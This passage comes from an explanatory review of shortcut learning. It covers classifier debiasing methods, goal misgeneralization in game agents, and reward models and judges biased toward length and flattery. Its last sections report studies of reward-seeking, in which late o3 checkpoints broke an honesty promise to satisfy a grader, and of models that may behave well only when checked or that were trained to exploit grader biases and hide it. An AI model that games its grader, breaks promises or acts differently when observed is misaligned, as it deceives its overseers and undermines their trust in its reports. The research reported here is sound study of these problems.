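The score for a pair of features equals 1 if they only ever appear together and 0 if they are unrelated. The search kept pairs that scored above 0.8 and recovered the planted links. A language model asked to name surprising correlations in batches of 1,000 texts was unreliable, though it generally found each link in at least one batch.

A cue is more likely to pass the threshold if it is rare elsewhere. Suppose all 50 Croatian texts in a dataset contain emoticons. If only 10 other texts have emoticons, the score is 0.97. If 500 others do, the score falls to 0.55 and the search discards the pair, even though every Croatian text still contains emoticons.

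### Comparing a model's favourites with the rest

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines which images a model selects, without looking inside the network. The tool is designed for models that match images with text, particularly in image search, where there is often no correct answer to score against. It captions every image in a collection, extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and has the model rank the images for a query such as "person". It then compares how often each description occurs among the top-ranked images with how often it occurs in the whole collection.

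When a model called AIMv2 searched a set of face photographs for "person", the share of smiling people was 12 percentage points higher among its top images than in the whole set. The share of Asian women was 19 points higher. Smiling faces were also overrepresented in the results for "good". When the researchers repeated the "person" search on a second set of faces, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction, though some almost disappeared. For one model, the overrepresentation of shirts fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

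The captioning model may itself be biased. Let α be the share of images with a smile in which the caption mentions it, and β the share of images without one in which the caption mentions it anyway. Then, on average,

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

If α is 0.8 and β is 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14. The direction of the difference stays correct as long as α exceeds β. Parent and colleagues conclude that the tool does not require unbiased captions. But they assume in their proof that the captioning model makes errors at the same rates among the top images as elsewhere. If the ranking model ranks broad smiles higher than faint ones, and the captions mention broad smiles more often, the tool could exaggerate the association or even report one that does not exist.

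Parent and colleagues also checked how well the descriptions predict which images a model ranks in its top 5%. With 16 descriptions per query, the average AUC was 0.93, higher than for the other methods they tested. With only two descriptions, the tool did worse than three of the four other methods on pictures of jewellery. A high AUC means that the descriptions track the ranking, but some of the associations they describe may be legitimate. The researchers leave it to people to decide which ones are harmful.

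### What each method needs to know

The methods differ mainly in what someone must supply before they can find anything.

| Method | What someone must supply | Cues it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| G-AUDIT | A record of the attribute for each example | Unrecorded attributes, and cues that work only in combination |
| Relevance maps | A person who knows where the evidence should be | Cues spread over the whole input |
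| Concept probes | Examples labelled with the suspected concept | Anything nobody thought to label |
| Sparse autoencoders | A person who can recognise a feature from examples | Activity that the features leave out, and features nobody can interpret |
| SPELUNKA | A collection of images and a captioning model | Whatever captions do not mention |

Among the methods in earlier sections, a partial-input test needs someone to say which part of the input the intended rule depends on, and OODSelect needs labelled data from another source.

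Clustered relevance maps, sparse autoencoders and SPELUNKA can all reveal an unsuspected cue before it causes a failure, but a person still has to recognise that the cue is irrelevant. This was easy for the horse tag and the pronouns, but it is much harder for the traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. These traces cover the whole image, so a relevance map has no specific area to highlight. Captions don't mention them, and a person shown a feature that responds to them may see only unrelated photographs. G-AUDIT could score them if the collection included camera records, but many collections don't.

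A cue can also go unnoticed because it is a feature of the object the network is supposed to examine. In the glaucoma experiment described earlier, a network could score perfectly by using the size of the visible disc. A relevance map would have highlighted the optic disc, where a doctor would also look, and a caption would have mentioned the disc too. To catch such a cue, someone has to think of size as a possible shortcut, then vary the size of the disc while keeping the signs of disease fixed.

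## Whether training can remove a shortcut

Once designers know which cue a model relies on, they can try to train a new model that relies on it less. Researchers have proposed many methods and compared a large share of them on Waterbirds, the benchmark of land and water birds mentioned earlier.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the validation set, which designers use to choose a model's settings, and in the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

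Bird type and background together define four groups. The table shows each group's size in the training data and the accuracy that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports for it under ordinary training.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

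The worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, was 72.6%. The average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, was 97.3%, and would still have been about 96.5% if the network had misclassified every waterbird on land.

### Minimizing the worst group's loss

The 56 waterbirds on land have little influence on the average loss that ordinary training minimizes. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

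objective = max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Sagawa and colleagues do this by adjusting a weight for each group during training:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Draw a training example and calculate its loss. Multiply its group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model to reduce the loss on that example, with a step proportional to its group's weight.
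4. Repeat with further examples.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so the model learns more from them. The method needs to know the group of every training image.

Group DRO often achieves little on its own. A large network can memorize its training images, which brings its loss close to zero on every image and so in every group. This satisfies the objective even if the network has merely memorized the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularization, meaning restrictions that keep a model from fitting its training data perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test set.

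| Regularization | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Much stronger penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Training stopped after one pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

With the usual settings, ordinary training and group DRO both classified every training image correctly, and on a dataset of celebrity faces they had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. Regularization lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, because a model that cannot fit every example lowers its average loss most by fitting the small groups poorly. Group DRO avoids this because it minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss.

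Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. If C is 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. In their final comparison, with settings tuned for each method, group DRO reached 91.4% and ordinary training reached 63.7%.

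### Balancing the groups

A simpler remedy is to make the groups the same size. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) kept all 56 waterbirds on land and a random 56 images from each of the other groups, discarding more than 95% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO and 85.5% for ordinary training. The gap between balancing and group DRO is within the variation between runs.

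Balancing works because it makes the background agree with the bird only half the time. In the worked example of the core feature and the larger cue, the first training step with balanced groups would leave the cue's weight at zero. Equal group sizes should also reduce the geometric skew described there, since no group has more chances than another to contain hard cases.

Keeping all the images and drawing from the small groups more often gave 87.6%. This reweighting depends more on regularization, because every example stays in the training set and a network can still memorize it. Training was also stopped early for the best reweighted models.

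The 85.5% for ordinary training is much higher than the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues found. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Tuning alone may therefore produce some of the improvement that other studies attribute to a new method.

Balancing did much worse than group DRO on MNLI, where the cue was a negation word in the second sentence. Group DRO reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group, while both kinds of balancing stayed below 70%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the cue helps with too few sentence pairs to justify discarding so much data.

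### The network had already learned the birds

Low accuracy on waterbirds on land could mean the network never learned what waterbirds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different agreement rates and measured worst-group accuracy.

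| Agreement rate in training | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The networks recognized the birds almost equally well on grey backgrounds, whatever the agreement rate. They had learned the core feature but gave it too little weight when the background was misleading.

Retraining only the last layer of a network can reduce its reliance on a shortcut, and it takes little computation. The last layer multiplies each feature computed by the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on a small set of validation images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and the method needed no group labels for the training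 images.

The network may have learned to recognize birds from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds, since it was trained on ImageNet first and ImageNet includes many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran similar tests on networks without that earlier training, using images with a simple digit at the top and a harder picture at the bottom. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer recovered nearly all the accuracy available from the harder picture. When the digit always matched and the harder picture was a car or a truck, a new last layer recovered much less. Shah and colleagues had found that networks relied entirely on the digit in this same pairing.

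Texture was also harder to correct this way. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81% for a network trained entirely on those images. So only part of the preference for texture seems to come from the last layer.

### Labels that enter through the validation set

Liu and colleagues set out to avoid labelling the groups in the training data. Their method, Just Train Twice, has two stages:

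1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited time, and collect the set E of training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a second model from the start, counting each example in E several times:

loss = λ × (total loss on E) + (total loss on all other examples)

The method assumes that the first model learns the cue early and so makes most of its mistakes on examples where the cue conflicts with the label. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of its errors but only 1.2% of the training data. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%.

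But Liu and colleagues chose λ and the length of the first stage to give the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires knowing the group of every validation image. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than for their ordinary model. With the same change, the worst-group accuracy of a similar method, Learning from Failure, fell from 78.0% to 44.1%.

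Just Train Twice needs few labels. It reached 86.9% with only 119 labeled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still identify the cue before labeling even a few images.

The other methods have the same dependence. Across four datasets, Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings without group labels in the validation set reduced worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Waterbirds was designed with balanced backgrounds in its validation set, but a random split of ordinary data would contain very few examples that conflict with the shortcut, which makes it harder to choose a model that avoids it.

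### Several environments instead of group labels

Data from several sources can take the place of group labels. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, which treats each source, such as a hospital, as a separate environment. Its central assumption is that causal features have the same link to the label in every environment, while the link between spurious features and the label varies (Müller and Berens, 2026, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*).

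The method looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in all the environments at once. The practical version minimizes

sum over environments of [loss + λ × (slope)²]

The slope is the rate at which the loss in that environment would change if all the model's scores grew slightly. It is zero when the model's confidence is right for that environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on the coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues later used to study gradient starvation. The training data has two parts, which serve as the environments. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one part and 90% in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both.

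A model that uses only colour should give odds of 4 to 1 in one environment and 9 to 1 in the other. Because it must give the same odds in both, it gives odds in between, and the slope is not zero in either environment. A model that uses only shape should give odds of 3 to 1 in both, so its slope is zero in each. Colour gives the lower loss, but when λ is above about 20, shape gives the lower total.

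Invariant risk minimization raised accuracy on the test data, where colour is usually misleading, from 17.1% with ordinary training to 66.9%. It lowered accuracy on the training environments from 87.4% to 70.8%.

#### Too few environments

In 2021, Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved that the method can fail when there are too few environments. In their linear model, the method finds the intended rule if the environments outnumber the spurious features and differ enough from one another. With fewer environments, a rule that uses spurious features can meet the method's condition in every environment and have a lower loss than the intended rule.

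Suppose, for example, that each coloured digit also has a patterned border. The border matches the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while colour matches it 80% and 90% of the time, and the two cues make their errors independently. In both environments, a rule that adds the cues together is right 97% of the time when they agree, and it can guess when they disagree. Its overall accuracy is 85% in each environment, compared with 75% for shape, and its slope can be zero in both. These two environments therefore give no reason to reject the rule, though it would fail wherever both cues reversed.

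Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, for non-linear models, the method can fail badly unless the test conditions are similar enough to the training environments, even though it was designed for test conditions that differ from them.

#### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with methods designed for new conditions on DomainBed, their set of seven datasets with several environments each. As noted earlier, careful ordinary training matched these methods, and none beat it by more than one percentage point on average. On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimization had a clear advantage only when they chose settings using data from the test environment, scoring about 68% to ordinary training's 58%. When they used only data from the training environments, both methods scored about 52%.

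DomainBed is weaker evidence about shortcuts than about new conditions in general. On several of its datasets, models' accuracy in the original conditions closely tracks their accuracy in new ones ("accuracy on the line"), so the cues they rely on may still work in the new conditions. If so, a method that removed one of those cues would not improve accuracy.

### Why the data cannot identify the cue

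Yong Lin and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in general, no method can separate core from spurious features using only inputs and labels from a single mixed dataset. The earlier argument about same-source tests also applies to training. If the data are consistent with either shape or colour being the core feature, a training method returns the same model in both cases.

Removing a shortcut requires extra information to identify which feature to drop. This information can be group labels, a division of the data into environments, or an assumption about the shortcut, such as the one in Just Train Twice that models learn it early. Lin and colleagues suggest that knowing when or where each example was collected can sometimes help recover the environments.

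Just Train Twice assumes that the cue is easier to learn than the core feature, which can be wrong. If the core feature is easier to learn, the first model will make its mistakes on images that are blurred, unusual or wrongly labelled, and the second model's training will give those images extra weight.

### Larger training steps

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across many datasets and kinds of network, up to the point where training broke down. Changing only the learning rate shifted accuracy on balanced tests by up to about 50%.

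Their explanation starts from the finding that networks learn the easier cue early. Large steps then quickly increase the size of the scores, so the network becomes confidently wrong about the conflicting examples. Suppose 5% of examples conflict and a model relies only on the cue, giving aligned examples a margin of k and conflicting ones a margin of −k. With the loss from the worked example, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the conflicting examples account for this share of the total loss:

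| k | Share from conflicting examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 5 | 98% |

Examples that conflict with the shortcut cue come to dominate training without anyone labelling them as conflicting. Barsbey and colleagues describe this as an implicit reweighting and compare it to two-stage methods such as Learning from Failure. Like those methods, it assumes that the cue is the easier feature to learn, and it cannot work if the cue predicts the correct label in every training example.

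### Language guidance and unlearning

Language models contain information about objects that image labels lack. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of using it. Explicit guidance trains an image network so that its features for two classes are about as similar as a language model's representations of those classes' descriptions. Implicit guidance inserts a frozen piece of a language model between the image network and its final classifier.

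The gains on Waterbirds were small. Accuracy on images of waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% with ordinary training to 18.2% with explicit guidance and 20.2% with implicit guidance. The absolute figures are not comparable with those in the other studies, which started from much higher accuracy, but most of the problem clearly remained. Descriptions of waterbirds may not help much because they are likely to mention water.

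Unlearning is further training that weakens something a model has already learned. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to links between objects and their usual backgrounds. The most successful version uses one set of images that show an object without its usual surroundings, and another that show the surroundings without the object. Training then minimizes

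loss on the images to retain + λ × penalty on the images to forget

The training penalizes the model when it still predicts an object that isn't there. With CLIP on Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 54.4% for ordinary training and 77.1% for a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the study's own Waterbirds data.

The method also worked on models that answer questions about pictures. On one benchmark of 2,400 questions, it corrected 464 of a model's answers and made 18 correct answers wrong. The information about the cue comes from how the images are divided. A language model proposes backgrounds that often accompany an object, and a detector finds them, so the method will miss any cue that the language model does not propose or the detector does not detect.

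### Separating the cue inside the network

Other methods are designed to remove the cue from the features a model uses for diagnosis. Müller and Berens compared several of them on medical images. In the chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex, which matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. In the retinal scans, the task was to detect small deposits called drusen, and the cue was an artificial image filter.

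Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to predict the cue from the network's features, and it trains the network to make that classifier fail. Feature splitting divides the features into one part for the diagnosis and one for the cue, then minimizes

classification loss + λ × (statistical dependence between the two parts)

The table gives AUCs on test images where the cue was unrelated to the diagnosis (balanced) or indicated the wrong diagnosis 95% of the time (reversed). The version of splitting shown measures dependence between the two parts by distance correlation, which is zero only when they are independent.

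| Training | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, reversed | Retina, balanced | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing the groups | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Splitting | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Splitting and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining splitting with rebalancing. On the X-rays, however, rebalancing alone did about as well, and the difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the variation between runs. Splitting did clearly change what the network encoded. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the diagnostic features 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combination, compared with 50% by guessing. The rebalanced network still encoded sex to some extent but relied on it much less.

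All of these methods needed a label for the cue on every training image. A correction made for one cue at one hospital may also fail elsewhere, as Yang and colleagues found when they tried to close performance gaps between groups of patients.

### What it costs on familiar data

The three methods below reduced average accuracy on Waterbirds by about four points. This average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it estimates accuracy on a test set from the same source.

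| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, with method | Average, ordinary | Average, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Training and validation | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | Validation | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| New last layer (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Validation | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |

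Some loss of average accuracy is expected, because the background helps to classify 95% of the images. Unlearning in CLIP lowered average accuracy from 93.5% to 90.9%.

Some remedies did not lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Explicit language guidance raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 95.1%, although implicit guidance lowered it to 93.4%. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates improved accuracy on ordinary image benchmarks, and they suggest that these benchmarks also contain rare examples that conflict with a shortcut.

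Whether a loss of four points is worth accepting depends on how often the cue will fail. The ordinary model of Liu and colleagues classified about 98.6% of aligned images and 73.1% of conflicting ones correctly. It would make fewer errors overall than a model that scored 93% in every group if more than about 78% of images were aligned.

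## Shortcuts in agents and in models that grade AI outputs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. It tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward doesn't specify which properties of the situation the agent should respond to, so an agent can learn a shortcut just as a classifier can.

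### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. With enough training levels, agents learned to play almost perfectly, even on the test levels. But this was a same-source test, because the coin was at the far right of every level.

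Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the same kind of level, with a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. They tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Moving right had led to the coin in every training level, so this cue had an agreement rate of 100%.

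An agent that ignores the coin can still collect many coins, because they often lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of such levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues accounted for coins collected by accident by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

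Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to run past it, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. The shortcut of running right failed in even fewer than 2% of the levels, because it still collects some randomly placed coins. If it collects about 55% of them, as in the follow-up, an agent that ignored the coin would have missed it in only about 0.9% of the training levels.

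The amount of variety needed in training differs between tasks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze game with cheese always in the top right corner, and the agents then went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers instead placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner during training, agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

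In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice is a failure only if the designers wanted the agents to seek lines.

### Why the agent fails competently

Langosco and colleagues call such failures goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what the designers rewarded. An agent must jump over obstacles to reach either the coin or the end of the level, so it learns to jump whichever one it is pursuing. Moving the coin changes where the agent should go but not the skills it needs to get there.

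To distinguish this from ordinary incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is following a rule that pursues nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent's reward is low and, on average over its paths,

probability of τ if the agent pursues some reward > probability of τ if it pursues none

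An agent that crosses a difficult level but goes past the coin meets this test, while one that runs into a wall does not. The result depends on which rewards and rules the analyst considers and how likely each is at the outset. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only in a small grid world.

Some shortcuts involve objects rather than places. In a game called Keys and Chests, agents received a reward for each chest they opened, which used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

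Robots can have similar problems even when they learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained four large robot models on simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations per task. They then put three to five unrelated objects on the table. On a stacking task, the success rate of one model, π0.5, fell from 94% to 61%, and the rates of the other three fell by 23 to 38 percentage points.

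Sun and colleagues retrained the models with a penalty for attending to parts of the image that didn't matter to the task. π0.5 then succeeded 88% of the time with the extra objects present. The improvement fits their view that the models had relied on irrelevant parts of the image. But the extra objects were new to the models, so some of the original drop in success may have come from unfamiliarity rather than from a cue that had stopped working.

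### Graders that reward the wrong property

A game can check whether the agent has the coin, but no simple program can check whether a chatbot's answer is good. Developers therefore often train a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. In the usual formula,

probability that people prefer answer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Some graders are reward models, which learn from people's choices how to score a chatbot's answers. A reward model is a kind of classifier, so it can learn any cue that tracks those choices, such as length. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Other graders are language models instructed to judge answers.

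In 2025, Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models preferred the answer with more of the property in over 60% of cases, and their preferences differed from people's about 40% of the time. In the training data, the average correlation between these properties and people's choices was −0.12, but with a strong reward model's choices it was 0.36. Further training on examples that broke the link between these properties and the preferred answer reduced the disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

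Language models used as judges can also favour longer answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues examined AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The same model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. After a statistical correction for length, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought the benchmark's ranking of models closer to a ranking based on people's votes.

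Agreement with the user is another cue. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model on answers to users who held common misconceptions. The model scored an answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time.

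#### How training strengthens the cue

A small bias in a grader can have a large effect on the model that trains against it. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are long, and long and short answers are equally good on average. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the grader's score equals an answer's quality, plus a bonus of 0.2 for long answers. This grader picks the better of two random answers about 97% of the time, so it would do very well on a same-source test.

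Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of every answer by e^score, then rescales them to add up to 1. Since quality is the same for both lengths, only the bonus affects their proportions, and the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, in every round.

| Rounds of training | Share of long answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

Quality would rise too, but the answers would become needlessly long. Training a chatbot against a grader also changes the answers the grader scores, so the grader's accuracy on the original answers may not carry over to the new ones.

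The gain in the first round is close to the covariance between length and score, which is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 points. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how a trait spreads when the individuals that have it do better than average. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the reward depended only on an action's quality, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

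Training can make a model's answers longer even when the grader has no bias toward length, if the longer answers the model happens to produce are better on average. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots with a reward based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement that training on ordinary reward models had brought. However, they measured the improvement with simulated preferences, and the simulated judge may also have favoured longer answers.

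A model can also learn about a grader's biases and deliberately exploit them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of a model that researchers had trained to do this and hide it, so that others could practise detecting it. The model shows that this behaviour can be trained in on purpose, but doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

### When the cue is the grader's approval

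A language model that has information about how developers train such models could use a more general cue than answer length, namely what the grader is likely to approve. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably notice. This model is seeking reward, but it is not reward hacking because it behaves as the designers wanted.

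A reward-seeking model and one that follows its designers' intentions therefore behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a grader preferring one style of code and users preferring another.
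2. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and see whose preference each follows.

The documents had to cover both parties because, in early trials where they covered only one, models often inferred that the other wanted the same thing. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must endorse the law.

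If R is the share of solutions that use a given style, the measure is

gap = logit R (grader wants the style, users do not) − logit R (users want it, grader does not)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

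#### Breaking a promise to finish the task

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set said the reverse.

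| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break the promise, and multiplied the odds for the late version by about 68. The late version often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward.

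The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion barely changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep most of its promises, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. The early version broke fewer promises after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty so much.

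The programming styles gave a similar result. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to side with the grader against users or developers rose during the run. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger on some sets of tasks than on others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

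Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning and did not reproduce the main finding. Olmo 3 differs from the original model in too many ways to say why, but the result is evidence against the idea that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

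### What variety can break

The agents in CoinRun stopped relying on the right-hand end of the level once training included levels with the coin elsewhere. Varied training works against any cue that predicts reward in only some environments. It doesn't work against reliance on the grader's approval, which predicts reward in every environment because it produces the reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, an online post, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

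A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each training step in an environment multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds there by 1.1. Each environment has its own shortcut, which works only there and starts with a weight of 1. A general strategy that works in every environment starts at 1/10,000. Training lasts 200 steps in total, divided equally among the environments.

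| Environments | Steps that strengthen each shortcut | Steps that strengthen the general strategy | General strategy's weight relative to a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | about 2,800 |

The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar result. Even if reward-seeking is made less likely at the start, enough extra variety can still make it dominate by the end of training. In practice, training can strengthen a strategy only after the model tries it, so a strategy that is rare enough may never be strengthened.

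The same calculation applies to the intended rule, which is to do what the user wants. That rule also works across environments, and it may well start with a higher weight than reasoning about graders. When graders reward exactly what the designers intended, both strategies earn the same reward, so adding more environments with accurate graders would give training no reason to prefer either. Reward-seeking earns more where graders make mistakes, so adding environments with flawed graders could strengthen it.

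This is why Højmark and colleagues doubt that broader training data will remove reward-seeking. Methods that look for cues with the same link to the label in every environment would not help either, because the grader's approval is exactly such a cue. Better graders would reduce the advantage of reward-seeking, but training cannot penalise the strategy itself as long as the model correctly predicts what the grader will approve.

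### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, whereas a bird classifier receives the same photographs whatever it answers. An agent that always runs to the right seldom finds out what happens if it turns back, so it may miss the experience that would correct it. Its mistakes can also build on each other, and a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a clumsy one.

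Reward-seeking is also more flexible than an ordinary shortcut. A classifier that relies on water in the background keeps doing so when the water becomes misleading, whereas a reward-seeking model can work out what each grader rewards. It may behave well while it expects someone to check, and it may also recognise that it is being tested. Some models treated a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a trap and followed the users or developers instead, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues used training documents.

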